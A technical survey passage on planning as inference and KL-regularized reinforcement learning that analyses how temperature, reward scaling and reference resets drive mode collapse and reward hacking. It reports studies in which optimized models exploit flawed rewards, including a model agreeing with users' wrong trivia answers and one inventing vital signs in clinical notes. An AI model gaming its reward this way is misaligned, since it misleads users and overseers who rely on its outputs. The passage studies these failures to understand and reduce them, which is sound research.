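*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several different calculations. One finds the single most probable run, choosing the random outcomes as well as the actions. Another, called marginal MAP, finds the best list of actions to fix in advance, averaging over the random outcomes. A third, marginal inference, sums over all runs, actions included. In a random world, a planner needs the best rule for reacting to whatever happens, and none of these calculations quite provides it.

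Suppose an agent earns 1 for naming the side a fair coin lands on. If it looks at the coin before answering, it always earns 1. If it must choose its answer before the toss, as in marginal MAP, it earns 0.5 on average. In a deterministic world the agent has nothing to react to, so the best run, the best fixed list of actions and the best rule for choosing actions all earn the same reward.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that these types of inference all maximize the same quantity except for an entropy term, and they derive the term that corresponds to planning. They used it to build an approximate algorithm, which they compared with the alternatives on 5,000 small random problems. When the dynamics were very random, the algorithm beat even exact versions of the other types of inference. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exactly computing the most probable run or the best fixed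 list of actions worked better. In a further test, the agent could give up some reward to make its environment require fewer reactions. A planner based on marginal MAP made this mistake even though it replanned at every step, and earned 0.33. The new algorithm left the environment as it was and earned 1.

Even with the right type of inference, their general objective still favors gambles, because it averages the exponential of λ times the total reward, where λ corresponds to 1/β. At λ = 1 the gamble is still worth 5.4, and all of these methods choose it over the safe action. The objective becomes ordinary expected reward only in the limit as λ goes to zero. Because their planner has no base distribution to stay near, λ can go to zero without making the policy more random.

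### Not knowing the reward

So far, the agent has known the probability of each outcome. An agent that is still learning may not know these probabilities, or may not know what rewards its actions bring. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that the standard construction handles this kind of uncertainty badly, and they show it with a very simple problem.

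An agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. The first gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent does not know which. The others all give slightly less than 1. The agent should try the second action once, then keep choosing it if the reward is 2 and otherwise switch to the first for good. At worst, the trial gives −2 instead of 1, a loss of 3. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the trial is worthwhile when there are more than three rounds to play.

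The standard construction replaces the unknown reward with its average, which is zero, so it treats an action that may be the best exactly like one known to give zero reward. With 100 actions, a uniform base and β = 1, the agent tries the second action, which has a 50 percent chance of being the best, about once in 270 rounds. At β = 0.25, this falls to about once in 5,400 rounds. The "posterior" over actions is therefore not the agent's probability that each action is best, despite the name of the optimality variable.

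K-learning corrects this by averaging over the agent's uncertainty after taking the exponential, rather than before. Let Q be the long-run value of an action when the agent behaves optimally afterwards. The agent's beliefs about the world give a probability distribution over Q, and K-learning chooses each action with probability proportional to E[exp(Q / β)] under that distribution. For the second action, this means averaging the exponentials for Q = 2 and Q = −2 instead of using the exponential of their mean, zero. With 100 actions, the probability of choosing it is now 1.4 percent at β = 1, 22 percent at β = 0.25 and 99 percent at β = 0.1. In larger problems, the algorithm uses an approximation that adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward and shrinks the bonus as the agent tries that action more often. It also changes the temperature β on a set schedule.

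K-learning uses the same exponential average that made the gamble look attractive, but applies it only to the agent's uncertainty, because Q is already an expectation over random outcomes. Optimism about something unknown but fixed can help, since one trial reveals the answer for every later round, whereas a random outcome is drawn again each time.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compare methods by regret, the reward lost relative to an agent that knew the answer from the start. With even odds, the best possible regret in their problem is 1.5. Thompson sampling, an old method that draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs each time and acts as if it were real, has a regret of 2, and K-learning has at most 2.2. The standard method's regret grows in proportion to N even at its best temperature, which is infinite and makes the agent choose at random. In a harder test, the agent had to cross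 a grid by moving right at every step, with a small penalty each time, to reach the only reward. Thompson sampling and K-learning coped with large grids, but the standard method did not, both with exact tables and with neural networks. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the standard method performs very well where exploration is not the difficulty.

The distinction also matters for uncertainty about what people want. The delivery robot is certain about its reward, so the fact that it crosses the lawn 45 percent of the time at β = 1 does not mean it is 45 percent confident that the owner would approve. Suppose instead that it thought the owner was equally likely not to mind (a reward of 0 for the lawn) or to mind a great deal (−10). The standard construction would average these to −5, and the robot would cross 0.6 percent of the time, just as it would if it were certain the reward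 was −5.

The robot does worse if we include the owner's attitude in the model as another unknown and then condition on success. It crosses 29 percent of the time, and its confidence that the owner does not mind rises from 50 to 65 percent, though it has heard nothing from the owner. Averaging the exponentials, as K-learning does, also gives 29 percent. Crossing that often would be reasonable if one crossing taught the robot what the owner thinks and the lawn could recover from it. If the robot holds its beliefs about the owner fixed, as Levine holds the dynamics fixed, its crossing rate returns to 0.6 percent, but it still sees no reason to ask. To value an answer, it has to plan for what it might learn and how it would then behave. O'Donoghue and colleagues regard this calculation as the inference problem that was always part of reinforcement learning. It is easy for one question and one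 lawn, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

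## What happens as the temperature goes to zero?

As the temperature falls, the posterior policy turns into a reward maximizer. To see why, divide the posterior probability of one option by that of another. Z cancels, leaving

posterior(x) / posterior(y) = (base(x) / base(y)) × exp((reward(x) − reward(y)) / β)

Suppose that y has a higher reward than x. As β approaches zero, the exponent goes to negative infinity, so the odds of x against y go to zero. With finitely many options, the probability of every option below the highest reward therefore goes to zero. Options that tie for the highest reward keep their base odds at every temperature, so in the limit they share the probability in proportion to the base. An option that the base distribution excludes stays excluded. In the limit, the base therefore only excludes options and determines how tied options share the probability.

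The agent's choices approach the limit exponentially fast as β falls. If the best options have a combined base probability of A, and their reward exceeds the next best by Δ, then the odds of picking anything else are at most ((1 − A) / A) × exp(−Δ / β). At β = 0.1, the delivery robot keeps to the pavement on fewer than one trip in 50 million.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies language models that receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. As β falls toward zero, the posterior approaches the base model conditioned on being correct, which is threshold conditioning. But if β is exactly zero, the base model drops out of the objective, and every policy that is always correct gets the same score, whether it repeats one correct answer or keeps the base model's full variety of correct answers.

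### The scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so an agent can also approach the zero-temperature limit while β stays fixed. Levine recovers ordinary reinforcement learning by letting the rewards grow without bound. An engineer who switches to a reward model with a wider range of scores effectively lowers the temperature, perhaps without noticing.

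Some algorithms rescale the reward automatically. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward and, in its standard form, divides by their standard deviation. With yes/no rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and about 0.1 when one in a hundred is. At the same β, the reward is therefore scaled up about five times as much on the harder question.

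### Three plans

Suppose an agent has three plans. The ordinary plan has base probability 0.9, a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1. The good plan has base probability 0.0999, a proxy reward of 3 and a true value of 3. The exploit has base probability 0.0001, a proxy reward of 10 and a true value of −10.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy | Expected true value | KL from base |
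|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base only | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 86% | 14% | 0.06% | 1.29 | 1.28 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 76% | 23% | 0.8% | 1.53 | 1.38 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 4.58 | −2.04 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.08% | 99.9% | 9.99 | −9.99 | 9.20 |

Optimizing harder helps until β falls to about 2, because the agent mostly shifts from the ordinary plan to the good one. Below that, the agent chooses the exploit often enough to cancel the gain, and eventually chooses it most of the time. Multiplying the three proxy rewards by ten while leaving β at 5 would move the agent from the second row to the last.

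The change is abrupt because the logarithm of the odds of the exploit against the good plan is linear in 1/β. It starts at −6.9, the logarithm of the base odds, and rises by 7 for every unit of 1/β. While the logarithm is well below zero, this increase barely changes the exploit's probability, which stays tiny. Near zero, the same increase shifts most of the probability to the exploit. Halving β from 1.5 to 0.75 raises the exploit's share from 3 to 87 percent.

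The two options are equally likely at

β = reward gap / ln(base ratio)

which gives 1.01 for the exploit against the good plan and 0.99 against the ordinary one. The exploit therefore overtakes both at almost the same temperature. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the same formula. They tried it in a simulation with two groups of good answers, where the better-paid group was rarer under the base. The formula put the switch at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the preference flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

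The temperature at which the exploit takes over depends on the base ratio only through its logarithm, so rarity gives weak protection. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, with a base probability of one in ten million, it would still take over at a β of about 0.5. Testing at a higher temperature also gives little warning, because at β = 5 a thousand trial runs would more likely than not contain no exploit.

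As β falls from 5 to 1, each small increase in 1/β raises the expected proxy reward by a larger amount. The increase is proportional to the variance of the proxy reward under the current posterior, which is 0.5 at β = 5, 1.3 at β = 2 and 15 at β = 1. The variance grows because a rare plan with an extreme score adds more to it as the plan becomes more likely. Variance is never negative, so lowering β never lowers the expected proxy reward, and someone who tunes β by watching that reward will see it improve all the way down the table.

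### Collapse at ordinary temperatures

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings are already close to the zero-temperature limit. They consider the policy that would result if training solved the KL-regularized problem perfectly. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that is equally likely under the reference policy. The model would in effect give only one answer, even though β is positive. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus has the same effect.

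*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the opposite claim, with a proof that KL regularization "prevents mode collapse". The proof shows that the posterior gives some probability to every option the base allows. This is true at any positive temperature, but the probability can be too small to matter. In the three-plan example at β = 0.5, the agent would choose the ordinary plan about once in 7,300 tries. The two papers agree on the mathematics but use "collapse" to mean different things.

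When all correct answers earn the same reward, lowering β does not restore variety among them. Their relative odds stay the same as in the base model, so a correct answer that the base model rarely gives remains rare compared with the others. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most runs that answer was 1, which the base model already preferred.

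The posterior explains that preference but not the whole collapse, because it would have kept the base odds instead of eliminating the less likely number. Dymetman offers one reason training can go further than its target. A network usually cannot represent the posterior exactly, so training selects among imperfect policies, and at low β their scores depend mainly on how often they are correct. Dymetman's example has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93 percent of the time and nearly preserves the base's proportions among the correct outputs. Another is correct 98 percent of the time but gives a single output 88 percent of the time. Below a β of about 0.06, the second policy scores higher.

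GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. Their method picks the most familiar answer above a quality threshold, then adjusts the rewards of the other answers above the threshold so that all of them are equally likely in the posterior. In a test on creative questions, it produced more distinct answers than two standard methods and scored higher on a second reward model. But the method relies on the reward to identify good answers. Applied to the three plans with a threshold of 3, it would make the exploit as likely as the good plan. That would cut the exploit's share from 99.9 to 46 percent at β = 0.5, but raise it from 0.06 to 12 percent at β = 5, because the adjustment cancels the protection the base had given.

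### How engineers set the temperature

In robot planning, Honda finds that many researchers tune a fixed temperature by hand for each application. At lower temperatures, the robot pursues the objective more aggressively and can perform better, but it is less robust to disturbances and needs more samples, since few random plans land on a narrow peak. The extra computation is a reason to avoid very low temperatures, though it is unrelated to errors in the reward.

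The usual values of β for language models look small. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.04 in its controlled experiments and 0.001 for mathematics problems, and the RLHF Book lecture cites current training code that fixes β at 0.05. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and nothing rescales the rewards, β = 0.04 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(25), or about 70 billion.

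An alternative is to set a budget for the KL divergence and compute the temperature from it. The divergence rises strictly as β falls, unless all the rewards are equal, so any achievable budget determines exactly one temperature. Watson and Peters (2022), in *Inferring Smooth Control*, describe an established robotics method that computes the temperature from how much the objective would improve if the budget were slightly larger. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies the idea to language models that search for new solutions to a problem, finding a separate temperature for each starting point by repeatedly halving the range of candidate temperatures. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) gives the budget in that method as ln 2, about 0.69 nats, measured relative to equal weights on the sampled attempts.

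For the three plans, a budget of ln 2 from the base gives β = 1.26. Without the exploit, the same budget would give β = 0.80, and if the exploit then appeared at that temperature, it would take 78 percent of the probability. The budget therefore raises the temperature in response to an extreme score, and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* describes this as an advantage because it keeps a few outliers from dominating an update. Even so, the agent uses the exploit 8 percent of the time, and its expected true value drops to 0.73, below the base's 1.20. Watson and Peters note that a suitable budget is hard to specify because it depends on the problem and its dimensions, and that an estimate from too few samples may exceed the budget. They prefer to choose the temperature by how many samples still carry real weight.

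Other methods adjust β during training. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a language model to design power converters, adjusts β to hold a target divergence, as the first work on language models did, so a model that has barely moved from its base gets a lower temperature until it moves. *FG-ExPO* (2026) weakens the penalty on batches of questions that the model mostly gets wrong and strengthens it on easy ones. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, lowers β in steps from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to zero.

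### Resetting the reference

Training often runs in rounds, and engineers sometimes replace the base model with the current model at the start of each one. Every round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward / β) again. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is proportional to

base(x) × exp(k × reward(x) / β)

which is the posterior for the original base at temperature β/k. An agent that chose among the three plans at β = 5, with a reset after every round, would use the exploit 33 percent of the time after five rounds and 99.9 percent after ten. The β in its settings would still be 5.

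Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured how closely real training follows this rule. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model for eight rounds on two small tasks: choosing the next safety test to run and choosing the next step in checking a physics solution. They started at β = 0.375, so the ideal temperature after eight rounds was 0.047. The effective temperature was about 3 times the ideal in the first task and 3.5 times in the second, because each round had a limited number of updates. With that correction, the formula's predicted changes in the model's choices correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 and 0.89.

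The rule describes the optimum but not how training reaches it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared resets at β = 0.3 with an uninterrupted run at β = 0.06. As the rule predicts, the proxy rewards were similar once the resets had made the effective temperatures equal. But the true reward, for which they used a separate, stronger reward model, was significantly higher with resets. Neither a lower fixed β nor a schedule that lowered β in step with the resets did as well. The researchers attribute the difference to long rounds, which let training settle where small changes to the model's weights hardly affect the reward, and where they found the proxy more accurate. The effective temperature alone therefore doesn't determine how much damage a wrong reward does in practice.

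### Taking the most probable output

Engineers often want one decision instead of a random draw. If they run the most probable plan, they maximize reward + β ln base. With a uniform base and predictable results, the most probable plan is the one with the highest reward, whatever the temperature, so the posterior's spread over other plans has no effect on the decision.

With an informative base, the outcome depends on the temperature. In the three-plan example, the most probable plan is the ordinary one at β = 1 and the exploit at any β below 0.99. The good plan is not the most probable at any temperature. Turning down the randomness of a finished language model is similar to lowering β but not the same, because it sharpens the differences that come from the base as well as those that come from the reward.

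According to Honda, robot planners commonly execute the average plan instead. This can also fail, because the average of a plan that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right may run into the obstacle.

### Training without a penalty

Training for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, now often leaves out the KL term. Ackermann and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it in 2025, while a Kimi team kept it that year for stability. By 2026, according to the RLHF Book lecture, the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 had neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". In tests of TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so its developers set β to zero.

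The lecture gives two reasons for the shift. First, automatic checks of correctness are much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models, so there is less need to guard against it. (The next section covers experiments with learned and flawed rewards.) Second, agents that use tools may act for more than twenty turns, and the program that generates their actions can differ slightly from the one that trains them. In TMax, instability grew beyond ten turns and was absent below five. Developers now worry more about the model drifting from the policy that generated its latest data than from the original.

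Many recipes therefore still limit each update, but they measure distance from a policy that is itself updated during training. Like resetting the reference, this limits how fast the model changes but lets it move any distance eventually.

Practice varies, and several 2026 papers found that removing the penalty caused problems. In *ReToolSQL*, the entropy of a model trained at β = 0 fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and its accuracy levelled off earlier than with the gradual schedule. *Target Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO without the penalty got worse during training when reward came only at the end of a task. *GUI-Libra* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, kept the penalty with a coefficient of 0.005. This preserved entropy and made scores on recorded data a better predictor of success in live use.

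With β set to zero, a model approaches the zero-temperature limit gradually. Suppose an idealized learner multiplies every option's probability by exp(s × reward) at each step, for some small step size s, and renormalizes. After t steps it has reached the posterior at temperature 1/(s × t), so the temperature falls as training continues but stays above zero if training stops early. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that, under idealized learning, the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly, and that maximizing expected reward itself creates the pressure towards collapse. A KL penalty opposes that pressure and stops the temperature from falling below β. Without one, the temperature depends on when the engineers end the run.

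## Does an inference-based agent still exploit errors in its reward?

An inference-based agent still exploits errors in its reward, because the formula for the posterior contains the proxy reward but not the true value. The agent therefore favours an overrated option as if it were good. When two options have the same base probability, their posterior odds depend only on the gap in proxy reward divided by β. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trace reward hacking in image generators to this dependence. If two images have the same base probability and the worse one has a proxy reward 1 higher, the generator produces it 2.7 times as often as the better one at β = 1, and 55 times as often at β = 0.25. The same formula improves the output when the proxy ranks the two images correctly.

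### When harder optimization stops helping

Whether a lower temperature raises the true value depends on a correlation. The expected true value is the sum of base(x) × exp(proxy(x) / β) × value(x) over all options, divided by Z. A small increase in 1/β raises each term of the sum in proportion to its proxy reward, and raises Z in proportion to the expected proxy reward. The expected true value therefore changes at the rate

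E[value × proxy] − E[value] × E[proxy]

per unit of 1/β, with all averages taken under the current posterior. This is the covariance of the true value and the proxy reward. Lowering β raises the expected true value exactly while the two are positively correlated under the policy that the agent already follows.

Bakshi and Bose, who prove this result for robot planners, also work out the size of the first improvement. For small moves away from the base distribution, the gain in true value is about

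√2 × correlation × standard deviation of the true value × √KL

where the correlation and the standard deviation are those under the base distribution. A designer who checks a proxy on ordinary outputs is measuring that correlation, and it says little about what happens later, when the posterior has moved to options that the proxy scores unusually high. In the three-plan example, the correlation turns negative at a β just above 2. With only two options it can never change sign. For the delivery robot whose owner cares more about the lawn than about speed, the proxy and the true value are perfectly negatively correlated at every temperature, and every reduction in β makes things worse.

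### A robot planner with a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose measured how much damage this does in practice. Their planner starts from a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step it takes the next 20 actions the cloned policy would choose, makes 256 noisy copies of this plan and simulates them all. A learned reward model scores each copy. The planner then averages the copies, weighting each in proportion to exp(score / β), and executes the first action of the average. These weights maximize the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from equal weights, so the planner is KL-regularized, with the noisy copies as its base distribution.

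The main tasks used two simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer or slide a plate. The reward models learned from pairwise comparisons of recordings. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs for each walker, and their choices matched the true ranking on 73 percent of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64 percent for Hopper. For the arm, a program supplied comparisons with some errors mixed in, and the two researchers also labelled several hundred pairs from video clips in random order. The planner simulated its plans with the true physics, so an inaccurate model of the world could not explain a failure.

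| Task and labels | Cloned policy | True reward, β = 0.01 | Learned reward, β = 3 | Learned reward, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

Lowering the temperature β reduced the true return in all five settings, and the worst result came in the setting that used human labels. At β = 3, the planner opened the drawer in all 20 runs. At β = 0.1 and below, it opened the drawer in none of 20, although the cloned policy it started from succeeded in 10 out of 10. At β = 0.01, the planner's true return was 76 percent below the cloned policy's.

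Given the true reward, the same planner at the same low temperature beat the cloned policy on every task except Hopper. The Hopper robot usually fell before the end of the run, and planning 20 steps ahead cannot predict that fall, so part of the Hopper loss is unrelated to the reward. Hard search can also help with a learned reward. On a window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of how many labels the reward model had. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, hard search no longer lowered the return on the drawer task, but it still cut the return on the plate task to 319.

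The reward model trained on human labels was the worst one to plan with, even though it was the most accurate on comparisons it had not seen, at 97 percent. In the recorded example, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The researcher who labelled the 300 pairs could not choose in 55 of them. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs with a model trained on all 300 pairs in their true order, and did equally well when 55 random pairs were dropped. When the 55 close calls were dropped instead, the drawer never opened, even with the remaining pairs in their true order. A planner chooses among plans that look much alike, and only close comparisons train a reward model to rank them.

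The correlation over the planner's own proposals was a much better guide. For the drawer model with 500 labels, accuracy on unseen comparisons was 88 percent but the correlation was only 0.07. For the Hopper model the correlation was 0.66, although its step-by-step scores barely correlated with the true reward on the labelled data. The formula for small moves predicted the initial change in true return to within 6 percent in 11 of 13 settings.

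### A rule for when to stop searching

Bakshi and Bose also prove how far such a planner can safely go. Let w be a plan's weight divided by its original equal share, so that w is 1 for every plan if the planner does no searching. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of (w − 1)², and its square root, s, measures how far the planner has moved. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the proposals, then

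true gain ≥ estimated gain − σ × s

The difference between the two gains is the average of (w − 1) × error, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large that average can be. The difference reaches this limit when the error overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight, w − 1, so no stronger guarantee is possible from σ alone.

Choosing the best of 256 plans gives s ≈ 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the best one lies nearly three standard deviations above the average, so a gain is guaranteed only if σ is less than about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. Drawing more plans requires σ to be even smaller, because s grows with the square root of the number of plans, while the top score grows much more slowly.

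Their theorem finds the weights with the best guarantee. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no weighting can guarantee a gain, and the planner should weight all plans equally. Otherwise each plan's weight should be proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds a cutoff, and zero below the cutoff. These weights maximize the expected score minus β/2 times the χ² divergence, and the right temperature is the one at which

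β × s = σ

These weights differ from the exponential weights that an optimality variable produces. When scores and returns are on a common scale, the condition for a guaranteed gain is that the scores correlate positively with the true return over the proposals. The theorem covers only the choice among plans at a single step and doesn't establish where the robot will be after many steps.

A planner can compute s from its own weights, but someone has to supply σ. The researchers estimated it by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true return and counting how often the reward model agreed. With that estimate, the arm succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86 to 94 percent of the cloned policy's return. With the reward model trained on human labels, the planner stopped searching altogether. The rule prevented disasters, but running the cloned policy alone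 would have done slightly better on the drawer and plate, and on the window task the rule gave up part of the gain from searching.

A real robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the pairs. When the researcher who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 calibration pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10. Calibration cannot reveal a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs. Correcting for the many pairs the first researcher had called ties brought the result back to 10 of 10.

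Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. When half of the 500 synthetic labels came from runs of the planner, hard search on the drawer task achieved a return of 834 instead of 504. Subtracting a penalty where five reward models disagreed raised this to 975, above the cloned policy's return. Without the labels from planner runs, the penalty still worked with synthetic labels, but with human labels the drawer opened in only one of ten runs, probably because all five models had learned the same mistake. The experiments are small, with simulated robots, two human labellers and mostly 10 runs per setting, but the effect persisted when a learned model replaced the exact physics and when the reward model saw only camera images.

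### Rare but enormous errors

To use the χ² rule, one must know how widely the errors vary. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models whose errors are occasionally enormous. It writes the proxy reward as the true value plus an error and examines what a KL penalty achieves for different kinds of error.

The answer depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare under the base distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that one text in t³ scores above t, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such texts 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average score by at least 10. Making a rare event happen with probability p adds roughly p × ln(p / base probability) to the policy's KL divergence from the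 base distribution, or 0.16 nats in this case. A policy that instead writes texts scoring above a million once in 100,000 tries also gains at least 10, but diverges by only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where a share e^(−t) of texts scores above t, gaining 10 from texts above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

Their first theorem shows that this works for any heavy-tailed reward, giving a policy with an expected reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. The second theorem covers light-tailed rewards, where limiting the divergence also limits the expected reward, and the gain vanishes as the divergence shrinks to zero. The third extends the first to language models by building a policy that produces the required mixture of texts one token at a time. If the true value is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, there are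 policies whose proxy reward grows without limit while their true value approaches the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

In control as inference, a heavy-tailed reward leaves the agent with no posterior. Z is the average of exp(proxy / β) under the base distribution, and this average is infinite at every temperature, so the posterior does not exist and the KL-regularized objective has no maximum. A literal optimality variable avoids this problem because its reward can never exceed zero. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe but that clipping can introduce other errors. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses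 into account.

The fourth theorem describes a good case. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as β goes to zero. The reason is that

exp((value + error) / β) = exp(value / β) × exp(error / β)

As long as Z is finite, the posterior reweights the true value and the independent error separately, so the true value has the same distribution as it would under a perfect reward. The covariance between the true value and the proxy equals the variance of the true value, which is never negative. Some of the KL divergence therefore comes from changing the error's distribution, which doesn't improve the true value, but optimizing harder cannot lower the expected true value.

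The last two theorems replace the exponential with threshold conditioning, which keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the base average, because nearly every output that exceeds a very high threshold does so through one huge error. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. An agent that conditions on a high score is therefore vulnerable to the same errors as one that maximizes a penalized score.

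Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with Starling. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely finds extremes, they also searched for token sequences with inflated Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against a typical 0.33, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02.

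So these reward models do not seem to allow catastrophic Goodhart, although the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error without proving it. Even where high-scoring policies with a small KL penalty exist, training might never find them, because the ones in the theorems are only one family among many.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues show that it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose scores are noisy for mediocre outputs but accurate for very good and very bad ones. As the score required for selection rises, nearly all the outputs that pass are mediocre ones with lucky scores. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

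### Reward models for language models

Earlier experiments had already shown that real errors are not harmless independent noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimized language models against these proxies and tracked the gold score. It first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

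d × (a − b × ln d)

for reinforcement learning, and

d × (a − b × d)

for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The second curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and by d = a/b the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the harm. Making the language model itself larger hardly moved the peak.

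Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the model reached a higher proxy reward at any given divergence, but its gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings, but the theory gives reason to expect it. The posterior has the highest expected proxy reward of all policies at a given divergence, but the derivation does not show that it has the highest true value.

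Gao and colleagues also argue that well-behaved, independent noise could only slow the rise in the gold score, not reverse it. They attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, for example, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in their own measurements, attribute the decline to errors that depend on the true value, though they do not rule out other explanations. The pattern also appears without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons.

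### Newer tests of regularized training

Reward hacking can occur even when the posterior is computed exactly, so it isn't always caused by a network's imperfect training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) showed this in one experiment. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. It was wrong 3.1 percent of the time. The researchers then tilted its probabilities towards the scores of a deliberately flawed judge, which they had instructed to reward agreement with the user. At β = 0.25 the error rate rose to 37.7 percent.

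Correcting the judge on typical outputs barely helped. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate was still above 33 percent, because 97 percent of those answers were correct and gave no information about the judge's mistake. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose drawing examples from a distribution that gives extra weight to outputs a model optimized against a slightly different judge might tend to produce. With 256 labels chosen this way, the error rate fell to 2.1 percent.

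The same thing happened in ordinary training on a more realistic task, writing clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, so the model could raise its score by inventing vital signs. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the original model, then trained the model against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 percent. When the eight notes came from the new distribution instead, the share fell to 1.0 percent. Another language model, not a physician, assessed the quality of the notes.

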